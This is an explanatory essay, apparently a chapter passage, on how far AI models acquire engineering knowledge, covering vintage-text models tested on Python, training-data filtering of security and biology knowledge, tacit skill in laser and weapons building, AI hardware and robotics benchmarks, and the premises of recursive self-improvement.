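Mathematics has a similar advantage, because a computer can check a proof if every step is written in a formal language. In 2017 Sotala observed that proof software could often identify which steps were valid but not which were worth taking. He suggested that combining it with intuition learned from a large library of worked proofs might eventually produce superhuman mathematicians.

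The theory of computation is a part of engineering knowledge that can be worked out by reasoning, and an AI has now added to it. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science about how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to certain problems. Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the release included a version for the proof checker Lean, and that a researcher who had worked on the problem for years said the proof contains a completely new construction.

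Unlike AlphaZero, today's language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, including mathematics, so their proofs draw on existing human knowledge. But a new proof shows that a machine can go beyond what people have written in a subject where it can check its results exactly.

Parts of software engineering can also be worked out by thought. Given the 210-byte code table and a precise description of each operation, an AI could simulate the processor and practise writing programs for it, much as AlphaZero practised chess. It could confirm at once that a sorting program had put a list in order, or prove that the program always would. But it could not learn from the simulation whether the customer wanted the list sorted by name or by date.

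## What language models learn about computing under different training

Developers can find out how much programming a language model works out for itself by leaving text about computers out of its training data. They have to do this before pretraining starts, because asking a modern model to ignore what it knows doesn't work as well. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o passages from books of 1905 to 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. A separate program then estimated when each continuation was written. Even with 20 examples in the prompt, the estimates for GPT-4o peaked in the twenty-first century. The researchers also pretrained a small model, GPT-1914, on books from 1880 to 1914. The program dated most of its continuations to about the right period, although they were less coherent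 than GPT-4o's.

### Python for a model from 1930

Levine and colleagues tested talkie and other vintage models on HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 short Python problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and a computer runs the result to see whether it works. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen examples, and a problem counted as solved if any of the model's 100 attempts worked.

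This rule is generous because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100). The test can therefore detect very slight ability, but a good score does not mean a programmer would find the model useful.

Each vintage model had a modern twin trained on web data. The results chart goes up to 25%, so even the twins solved no more than about 41 of the 164 problems. The vintage models solved far fewer, though their scores rose slowly and steadily with more training compute.

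The vintage models' correct answers were all either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt. Talkie's cipher decoder, for example, differed from the encoder by a single sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that talkie understands inverse functions. That is possible, since people wrote about arithmetic and ciphers long before 1931. But a model with 100 attempts might also find the answer by copying the encoder and changing a character or two.

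Python's notation is a convention, so talkie had to guess how to write anything that the examples did not contain.

The Python test also doesn't show whether a vintage model could come up with the idea of a computer. Levine and colleagues propose testing such models on inventions and discoveries made after their training text ends. Examples include a 1935 helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which described a single machine that could carry out any computation. Turing's paper would be a particularly good test because he needed no new measurements to write it.

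Talkie's filters missed some text from after its cutoff, and an earlier version with 7 billion weights could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of his laws. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) measured this leakage by asking several vintage models about historical events. The post-trained talkie gave correct information about 53.3% of 719 events from before its cutoff, but only 0.9% of 1,025 later ones. When an answer also had to include the right year, its score on the later events fell to zero.

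Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their model to the way libraries date journals and other series. Libraries may record the year a series began, so a volume from the 1960s can look like a text from before 1913. An engineering journal could bring in an article about computers this way. But any such leak would make a vintage model better at Python, so it cannot explain why these models did so badly.

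### Missing knowledge or a weaker model

Talkie might fail at Python because it has never read about computers, or because it is a weak model in general. Old text is harder to learn from, partly because scanning software makes many mistakes when transcribing it. In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

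Even so, talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and number tasks. It did worse on tests of knowledge, but the gap roughly halved when the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The similar scores on language and numbers make it less likely that general weakness explains the whole difference in Python.

Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on text from 1700 to 1913. They had only 54 billion tokens, so they ran the text through the model about two and a half times. They compared it with other models on school science questions and on a test in which the model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Random guessing would score about 25% on each.

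| Model | Text ends | Weights | Easier science | Harder science | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

TypewriterLM has more than four times as many weights as GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, but did no better on the harder science questions and did worse on the other two tests. Talkie beat GPT-2 XL on all three tests, but it has more than eight times as many weights.

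Part of the gap comes from unfamiliar English. Luo and colleagues selected everyday scenes that did not depend on modern life, such as cooking and fishing, and had a language model rewrite 2,048 of them in older prose. The modern model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while talkie rose from 51.2% to 52.3%, which reduced Qwen3-4B's lead from 15 percentage points to 1.7.

*Chronologic* (2026), a wider test of knowledge about the past, reports that recent reasoning models scored over 90% on questions about historical knowledge and on filling gaps in old texts. Talkie struggled even with filling gaps, although it outperformed GPT-4o at writing passages that might have appeared in a given historical setting. If larger modern models know talkie's own period better than talkie does, its Python must be poor partly because it is a weaker model in general, and not only because it lacks modern knowledge.

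A larger vintage model would help separate these causes. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to release one that summer at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They also estimated they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described the 13-billion-weight talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

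Nobody has tested a vintage model, one trained only on old text, with anything like the reasoning ability of today's best systems. Underwood and colleagues left open whether a model free of later knowledge could reason as well as one trained on the modern web. The supply of old text is fixed, so developers can't keep improving vintage models just by collecting more of it.

### A course in software repair

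In *talkie-1930-coder*, a developer using the name ricdomolm trained the talkie base model on 100,000 records of an AI agent repairing software, which gave it much more to learn from than a few examples in a prompt.

The developer then tested talkie on 446 real problems from software projects. To solve one, a model has to find the relevant part of an existing program and change it so that the program passes a set of tests. In five runs, talkie solved 23, 18, 20, 23 and 16 problems, an average of 20, or 4.48%.

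After the same training, the modern twin solved 31, 23 and 23 problems in three runs, or 5.75% on average, as ricdomolm reports in *talkie-web-coder*. The two models' scores differ by about six problems out of 446, which is small enough to be due to chance, given how much the scores varied between runs.

The twin was far ahead when both models had only a few examples to learn from, but after the same long training it had at most a small lead. A model that had read nothing about computers could apparently learn to repair software about as well as one that had read the web, at least at this low level of skill. Talkie's poor results in the Python test were therefore due at least partly to a lack of such training.

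A weakness of the comparison is that both models failed on about 95% of the problems, and such a hard test might not reveal a real difference in what they could learn. The twin's training data also included code only incidentally, and a model pretrained on a large collection of programs might have kept its lead.

### When developers remove one subject

Talkie's developers removed nine decades of science, technology and culture along with computing. Other developers have removed much less. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI cut material about computer attacks from some of the training for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish.

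According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot found security text in the new Kimi model's mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which developers continue training on selected text. It also found security tasks in the model's reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developers adjust its weights based on its score. The company removed both and kept general programming.

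K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and a similar version without the removals scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The removals doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%.

Even so, K3.1 Pro did far better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The score would have risen by 57.5 points without the removals and still rose by 48 with them, so about five-sixths of the improvement did not depend on the material that Moonshot took out.

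Much of the rest of the training could have helped the model learn about security. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* lists coding among the model's major advances, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the model received substantially more reinforcement learning than K3, across hundreds of kinds of task. Maier also concludes that the two models share the same base. If so, the new model kept whatever it had learned about security in pretraining, and Moonshot removed security material only from later training. Filters can also miss things, so some of that material may have remained.

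In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on data from which automatic filters had removed documents on dangerous uses of biology. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about the missing subject, but about as well on unrelated tests. The knowledge was also hard to restore through further training on up to 300 million tokens about the subject.

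But when O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could understand and use it. Talkie's prompt also introduced a subject missing from its training, but Talkie could do almost nothing with it.

One reason for the difference is that the filtered models had less to learn. They had read plenty of ordinary biology and chemistry, so they already knew most of the words and ideas in the documents they received. Talkie had never read about digital computers or programming languages, so it had little background for understanding instructions about them.

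Talkie's prompt was also less helpful, because talkie had to infer the rules from solved examples, while O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing information directly. Programming is a stricter test as well. A model can often answer a factual question if it finds one relevant sentence, but every line of a program must be right.

| Model | What developers left out | What the model could still learn from | Effect |
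|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Security material, in later stages of training | Pretraining text, modern programming | 81.0% on a security test, against 90.5% |
| *Deep Ignorance* models | Dangerous biology, from the start | The rest of modern science | Little knowledge of the subject, but able to use it from the prompt |
| Talkie | Nearly everything after 1930 | Older science, mathematics and prose | One-line programs and small edits to examples |

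Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. A useful next experiment would compare talkie, given a Python manual written in the English of 1930, with a model that knew modern mathematics and electronics but had read no code.

### Programming that nobody set out to teach

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. Most of its training text came from the web, and the rest came from books and Wikipedia. OpenAI had not set out to teach it programming, but some of the web pages contained code, and GPT-3 could write simple programs from descriptions in English.

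This surprised people at the time, but the ability was limited. OpenAI tested it the following year in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced HumanEval. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote the problems by hand so that a model could not have memorised the answers. GPT-3 solved none of them when given one attempt at each.

Much smaller models with more code in their training did better. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, solved 11.4% of the problems after pretraining on data that was about 8% code. OpenAI's Codex, with 12 billion weights, solved 28.8% after further training on 159 gigabytes of Python from public software projects. With 100 attempts at each problem, Codex solved 70.2%.

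Codex had about a fifteenth as many weights as GPT-3, so its extra Python training mattered more than size. Talkie's modern twin, another model trained on code only incidentally, also did far worse than Codex on the same problems with 100 attempts at each. GPT-3 and the twin learned something about programming from general web pages, but much less than Codex learned from a collection of programs.

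A model trained on far more general text might learn much more. If developers pretrained a model on 10 trillion tokens and only 1% of them were code, it would still train on 100 billion tokens of code, nearly twice as much text as TypewriterLM had on all subjects. A model can therefore train on a large amount of code even when code is a small share of its data.

Today's leading models can't show how well a model would program if its training data had included code only by accident, because their developers train them in programming on purpose. After Codex, companies added large collections of code to pretraining and rewarded models for writing programs that worked.

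### Security skills from training in programming

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In April 2026 Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and that the skills arose from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy (the ability to work through a long task without help).

The explanation is plausible because the subjects overlap heavily. Both finding a weakness and finding an ordinary mistake require working out what a program really does, which may differ from what its author intended. A programmer also has to understand a weakness to repair it, and much of that understanding would help someone exploit it.

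"Not trained for it" can mean several things. Mythos Preview had almost certainly read about computer security, since people discuss it all over the web. Under the cases used here, its pretraining would have covered security incidentally. Anthropic's statement is about what the company trained the model to do, which makes security an adjacent subject in the later stages of training.

Even this narrower claim is hard to check, because developers give models enormous numbers of programming tasks, some of which may involve repairing security flaws without being labelled as security training. A company can therefore be honest about its aims and still reward a skill it did not mean to teach. Moonshot found that security tasks had got into its own model's reinforcement learning without anybody planning it.

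Outsiders can't recover a list of a model's training tasks by testing the finished model, or from published weights, which don't include the training text. To check Anthropic's claim, someone would have to find the security tasks in the training material, remove them, train a second version and compare the two. Moonshot's comparison between 81.0% and 90.5% is the closest equivalent for Kimi. A similar result for Mythos Preview would mean that hidden security tasks had helped but that most of the skill came from elsewhere.

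Some developers train security skills deliberately. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes giving a model a real software project and a known flaw, then rewarding it for reproducing that flaw. The developers had to make the scoring precise because a large program can fail in dozens of other ways, and rewarding the model for one of those would teach it the wrong thing. This model's success on security tests would therefore not be evidence that training on programming alone is enough to teach these skills.

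### How far training in one subject carries over

Security involves several skills, which do not always improve together. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) gives results for CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known flaws in real software. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Kimi K3 scored 82.9%.

Kimi K3 did much worse at longer and more difficult work. In tests by British and American government evaluators, published by NIST, the US standards agency, it attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. It was also well behind the leading models at turning flaws into working attacks.

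The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. A US official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. If it did, those outputs probably covered a lot of programming but little advanced security, because Anthropic blocks many requests for help with attacks. K3 would then have learned to reproduce flaws but not to exploit them well.

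That would be evidence against the idea that programming skill automatically brings the rest. But K3.1 Pro did much better on Moonshot's test, even though the company had removed the security material it found in the later stages. More training in other subjects seems to have overcome most of whatever held K3 back.

*Feyospace-v1* also compares different versions of the same models, which avoids some of the problems of comparing different companies' systems. Post-training aimed at coding did not reliably help with interactive security contests. Some versions became clearly better and others substantially worse, depending on whether their training examples taught the kind of reasoning the contests required. The paper also describes a Qwen model with 125 billion weights that could reproduce flaws but got no further before its developers gave it specific training in the next stage.

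Even within programming, training on one task may not improve a model's performance on others. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) examined models that developers had trained to fix reported problems in software projects, much as ricdomolm trained talkie. The researchers also trained two Qwen coding models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, to write, complete or repair code, one task at a time, and tested whether training on each task helped with the others. They concluded that developers should not take improvement on one benchmark as a sign of better coding in general.

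*Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) reports that coding models became better at general language understanding after further pretraining on prose about software engineering. The study did not establish whether they also became better at writing code. A model that reads a great deal about engineering may learn to understand engineers' writing before it can do engineering work.

The training method seems to matter as well as the subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved as much in other subjects, including coding, science questions and planning.

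To find out why, Huan and colleagues trained copies of the model Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Some copies learned to imitate worked solutions. Others learned by reinforcement, trying problems and receiving a reward for correct answers. The copies that learned by reinforcement generally did better in other subjects too, while those that imitated solutions often lost some of their general abilities.

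This may be because imitation pushes a model towards someone else's exact wording, including habits that are useful only in mathematics. With reinforcement, the model can keep more of its own way of working and strengthen whatever leads to correct answers. Checking a calculation or abandoning a bad approach is useful in programming as well as in a proof. But Qwen3-14B had already been trained on a lot of code, so the mathematics may have helped it use knowledge it already had. The same mathematical training would not have taught talkie how to write a comment in Python.

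## Electronics, machine building and hands-on skill

Software is easy to practise because a model can test a program immediately and learn from millions of finished ones. Hardware is harder, partly because a published description of a machine leaves out much of what its builders know. Tests are also slow and expensive, since somebody has to make the object and may break it. Results depend on materials and equipment too, so the same drawing may produce a good part in one workshop and a useless one in another.

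Some electronics work is close to programming. Engineers design digital chips in hardware description languages such as Verilog, writing out what each part of a circuit should do. A simulator can run the description and check its output against the intended output, so a model can practise Verilog much as it practises Python. But a factory then needs months to make the chip, and a mistake that didn't show up in simulation can mean paying for a second batch.

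### Skill that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is skill that practitioners have not written down and usually pass on by practice. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, describe it as knowledge embodied in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. In a newspaper article from the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they give the example of riding a bicycle. Most people can ride one, but few can say how, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a long list of instructions.

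The best-known study of tacit knowledge in a laboratory is *The TEA Set*, by the sociologist Harry Collins (1974), which traced how the skill of building a TEA laser spread from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it to seven laboratories in Britain. Collins began his interviews in 1971, about eighteen months after the Canadians announced the laser. Nobody he spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had already been published. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone with experience of it.

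Scientists kept some of the missing knowledge secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. British scientists who saw one another as rivals answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. An AI that had read every article would also lack this information, although the scientists could have published it.

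In other cases the builders did not know what mattered. One had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked. A British group made what looked to them like an exact copy of a successful laser, found that it did not work, and gave up. Another laboratory believed that one part needed extremely accurate machining, which it could not manage. But a second British laboratory had built a working laser with the same part filed roughly by hand, and an American one had done so using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

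A circuit diagram shows which parts are connected, but not how far apart they should be. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes people who had only a diagram and naturally put one large, heavy component on the bench, which made its connecting wire too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working laser would have built a frame to hold the component close.

Once somebody has noticed the problem with the wire, they can describe it in one sentence. A later article on the TEA laser did include scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors to check that the figures were right.

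Collins also makes a stronger claim, that all knowledge depends partly on rules that may be impossible to state. A student of algebra has to know that an *x* in chalk means the same as an *x* in print, but that it may stand for a different number in the next problem. A full list of such rules would never end. Even so, language models have learned them from examples in text, without being given a list, and do algebra very well. But mathematicians write down nearly everything they do with an *x*, while a person who files a piece of metal leaves hardly any record of how hard they pressed.

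MacKenzie and Spinardi studied a much larger project, the development of nuclear weapons. They interviewed American weapons designers and traced how the weapons had spread from one country to another. During the Second World War, physicists in the United States expected the design work to be fairly easy, but the Los Alamos laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

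The Soviet Union obtained a detailed description of the American atomic bomb from a spy and set out to copy it. Its physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, but the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

These delays reflect more than a lack of tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to produce the material in a country that the war had devastated. The designers' own statements are more direct evidence. By the 1990s American laboratories had simulation programs of up to a million lines, yet the designers insisted that these did not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if they died without training successors, the weapons would in a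 qualified sense be "uninvented". The textbooks would survive, but a new programme would partly have to reinvent the weapons.

Like the Soviet physicists, an AI with a perfect memory of the engineering literature would have excellent documents and great ability but still have a lot to find out.

### Experiment, sensors and simulation

The Soviet physicists did succeed, though, and someone must have been the first to learn each tacit skill, without a teacher. Collins accepts that a laboratory could reinvent the TEA laser without reading about it. One British and one French laboratory built a later version no more than six months after the Canadians. An AI with a workshop, good sensors and enough time could presumably rediscover skills in the same way. It could also measure and record how hard it pressed on the file.

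Robots can already learn some skills that people find hard to put into words. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the test's creator says he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras. Developers train a model on recordings of a person operating the robot by remote control through the same task hundreds of times. The operator has to be able to do the task but doesn't have to explain how. This is deliberate training in the sense used here.

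Simulation can replace some physical practice. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind used its language model Gemini 4 Argon to generate thousands of simulations from one real scene and to investigate why robots failed at tasks.

A simulator contains only what its designers thought to include. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* gives several examples. Fauna Robotics had a robot that could walk on almost any surface until it met one very high-friction, textured carpet, and the team responded by buying a lot of carpets. Fetch Robotics tested a warehouse robot in a simulation where people always went to the nearest robot. Real people did not, which had a huge effect on performance. Some of Agility Robotics' older robots occasionally shut down while crouching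 because a chip slowly flexed out of position. Engineers can add each of these problems to the next simulation, but only after a real robot has run into it.

### Circuit boards and mechanical parts

Designing hardware takes less physical skill than making it, since the design is a file. In 2024 the website Hackaday assessed language models' circuit board designs and concluded that people might as well do the job by hand. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said the model could turn a schematic, which shows how components connect, into a complete board layout ready for manufacture.

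According to Hackaday's *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (2026), Astra scored 69.3% (±10 points) on EEBench, a test of electrical-engineering work. Claude Opus 5 did about as well, but was slower and cost more. EEBench's developers also make a board-design system for AI agents, so they have an interest in agents that can design boards. Hackaday adds that a quick prototype is much easier than a commercial board, which must work in unusual conditions and pass checks by several engineers before production.

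Mechanical designers use computer-aided design (CAD) software, and an AI model can design a part by writing a short program that the software turns into a three-dimensional shape. *BenchCAD* (2026) tested general models and models specialised in CAD on writing such programs from pictures, editing them and answering questions about them. The models had trouble recognising small details, choosing the right operations and making exactly the requested change. They were also poor at parametric abstraction, which means expressing a design through adjustable dimensions so that an engineer can, for example, lengthen a bracket without redrawing it.

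A harder version, BenchCAD 2.0, came out in October. Its core set has 100 unpublished problems of six kinds, including making parts from dimensioned drawings, fitting parts into assemblies and reconstructing the connections on circuit boards. A program scores the answers from 0 to 1 by comparing them with reference designs. Innovation Post's *Dal disegno al pezzo* reports that Astra scored 0.59, Claude Opus 5.5 0.57 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 0.41.

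In assemblies, between 83% and 96% of the types of part that scored zero, depending on the model, had the right shape but were in the wrong place. In one clamping mechanism, Astra considered two positions for 36 jaws and chose the wrong one, so every jaw was 22 millimetres out. The clamp might look convincing in a picture, but anyone who tried to assemble it would soon notice the error. On a board with 101 components, Astra merged the 3.3-volt supply, the 5-volt supply and the ground into one connection, which would have short-circuited the board.

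OpenAI's own trial went further than a benchmark because it produced a physical device. Two employees spent less than a week on a side project to develop the device, which is used to talk to the company's coding agent. Astra helped to define the requirements, choose the components and design the case, circuit board and built-in software. The employees guided Astra and checked its work, but did not correct the files themselves.

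An outside supplier then made a small batch of prototypes in less than a month. Some tolerances (the permitted errors in a part's dimensions) were wrong for the supplier's processes, and the files lacked details needed to assemble the parts. The design went through several revisions before the prototypes were finished. Collins found similar gaps in the laser articles, and the remedy was much the same, in that the people with the design had to work with people who knew the workshop.

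These results show that a single general system can learn a good deal of electronics, mechanical design and programming together. They do not show what a model could design without special training. OpenAI advertised board layout and three-dimensional modelling as strengths of Astra, so it may well have trained the model for them.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

A system built for one engineering task might do better than a general one. The most famous example in electronics is AlphaChip, which Google researchers Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021). It places the large blocks of a chip, such as areas of memory, one at a time, then gets a score based on the estimated length and crowding of the wiring. Through repeated attempts, it learns which placements score well. The researchers reported that in under six hours it produced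 layouts at least as good as those of human experts, and Google has used it on its own AI chips.

Other specialists doubted this. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), rebuilt the parts of the method that Google had not released and compared the method with older ones. They found that it generally did worse than commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and applies a gradually stricter test for keeping them.

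Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the comparison was unfair because the critics had not pretrained the system on other chip layouts, had used far less computing power, had stopped training too early, and had tested it on outdated kinds of chip. If the reply is right, much of AlphaChip's ability comes from experience with earlier chips. By the critics' account, the special training brought little that older software could not do. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because much of Google's evidence comes from its own confidential designs.

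AlphaChip also does a much narrower job than Astra. It can't specify what a chip should do or write the Verilog for it, and its layouts aren't usefully comparable with Astra's score on circuit boards.

The robotics test RoboDojo allows a more direct comparison. It has 42 simulated tasks, and for a short time Astra had the highest average score, ahead of models trained specifically to control robots. According to Understanding Robots, Astra did very well on tasks that needed some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements, such as putting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models were more precise but could not handle tasks that depended on meaning. If the test had included a few more precision tasks, a specialised model might have had the highest average.

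Astra was also slow. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* says that the model had to pause for seconds at a time to think about its next movement, which is far too slow for most of what a robot does.

### Two robots in November 2026

Two results from November 2026 show how a general model and a purpose-trained one performed at controlling humanoid robots. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, had nine language models control a simulated humanoid, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Google DeepMind reported that a real humanoid running Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model built to control robots, had a success rate of 96% in two Mercedes-Benz factories. The two success rates are not directly comparable, because the first test was simulated.

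| | Artificial Analysis | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Simulated Unitree G1 | Real Apollo 2 |
| Work | Ten household and industrial tasks | Moving metal brackets from bins to trays |
| Preparation | Five practice runs per task | Weeks of extra training |
| Setting | New room layouts and lighting | Working production lines |
| Success | 61% | 96% |

The figures differ in almost everything that affects a success rate, so the gap of 35 percentage points does not measure the value of special training. Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the tasks in Artificial Analysis's simulated test varied enormously in difficulty. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, and Astra also did extremely well at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. No model got a single item of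 laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher the models put a total of five dishes in the rack. Astra might have beaten the robot at Mercedes-Benz if it had been tested only on the piano, but would have scored nothing if it had been tested only on the laundry.

In the factories, Gemini Robotics 2.5 only took loose brackets out of bins and put them into trays in the order each vehicle required. Success can depend heavily on the task. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the model's predecessor, Gemini Robotics 2, succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% at screwing one in. DeepMind's head of robotics, Carolina Parada, says developers have to choose between the greatest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many tasks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind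 unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

Both systems mix general and specialised components. Astra wrote programs to direct the robot, but a separate controller kept it balanced. Anthropic found in July that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that developers have already trained. DeepMind's system combines a model for movement with one that interprets instructions and camera images.

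The software between a model and a robot can change how well the model does a physical task. Laurente-Ticong describes a test by Robocurve in which Astra used real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With better controls, the same model succeeded in all 10 and took 4 minutes. A language model can therefore score poorly because its tools are clumsy, even if it has the skill to do the task.

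The language models could plan a route and hit the right piano key, but they had great difficulty grasping things. Whenever one got a box onto a shelf, it squeezed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. In a separate experiment, the researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once, even though their training data presumably included a great deal about fragile dishes.

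### Plans and objects

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks that people in the technology industry overestimate what intelligence can do. In *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, he argues that a smart machine may plan a better mousetrap, but that making it requires capabilities beyond any machine's control. New products come from a long process of trying a design, failing and changing it. He says no amount of superintelligence will ever be enough to simulate how material objects behave in the real world. In his view, the success of software companies has misled people, because software spreads easily and most of it needs no new devices.

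Fukuyama is right that a plan is not an object, but this is also true for human engineers. Most of them never smelt metal or run a chip factory, and few could make an electric toaster from raw materials. They send drawings to people who have the equipment, as OpenAI's employees did with Astra's files. An AI that can write an email and pay an invoice can do this too. It would then have the trial and error that Fukuyama considers essential, with other people carrying out the physical trials.

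His claim about simulation is also too strong. An imperfect simulation is still useful if it is accurate enough to rule out most of the bad designs before anyone builds them. The weapons designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed still needed judgement, but they kept using their computer programs.

Robots may eventually reduce the need for human hands. *Robot-Use Agents* argues that AI agents may soon be able to operate any physical robot or internet-connected device, as they already do digital tools. It accepts that delays between commands are long and that agents may control robots less reliably than established robotic systems do, which matters most where mistakes are dangerous.

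Someone must also build the robots. In Schneider's *The Robots Are Here*, a discussion with robotics analysts, the participants argue that smarter software can't make up for bad hardware or an expensive supply chain. They add that data about the physical world are scarce, while a language model can learn from an enormous amount of existing text.

Fukuyama's best example is city water supply, where the obstacles are people rather than materials. Engineers already know what a good water system looks like, but many poor cities don't have one. Residents don't want to pay more, workers fear for their jobs, the finance minister has other priorities, and in some places armed gangs make money by reselling water. An AI that knew everything about pipes and pumps and could direct people and firms would still need them to cooperate to get a system built.

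## What this means for recursive self-improvement

An AI that tried to improve itself would avoid many of the difficulties of building machines, because much of the work is software. It would still have to know how to design an AI. Good built this knowledge into his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Without that shortcut, the argument for recursive self-improvement needs five premises:

1. People build an AI that reaches some high level of general intelligence.
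2. The AI has its makers' knowledge of AI design, or soon gains it.
3. By using this knowledge, the AI can produce a better AI.
4. The gains do not shrink too fast from one generation to the next.
5. There are enough chips, electricity, data and time to continue.

In the argument for recursive self-improvement, only the premise about knowledge depends on whether intelligence brings engineering knowledge with it. Even if every highly intelligent machine could program from the start, people might fail to build such a machine, its makers might already have found every improvement worth making, each gain might be half the size of the last, or the chips might run out. These four possibilities would be about as likely if intelligent machines knew only what people had taught them.

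The premise also requires less than Good's definition. The AI must have the knowledge but need not have worked it out itself, so pretraining, lessons or a good library would be enough. Newton would not meet this requirement on his first day at a modern university, but he might ten years later.

An AI that knew what its makers know would not necessarily be able to improve on their work. By repeating what they did, it could build a machine about as good as itself. To build a better one, it would have to discover something new or use more computing power, as developers do whenever they replace one model with the next.

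### Chalmers's version and Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Chalmers set out a careful version of the argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine with human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one that is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that people will build AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it.

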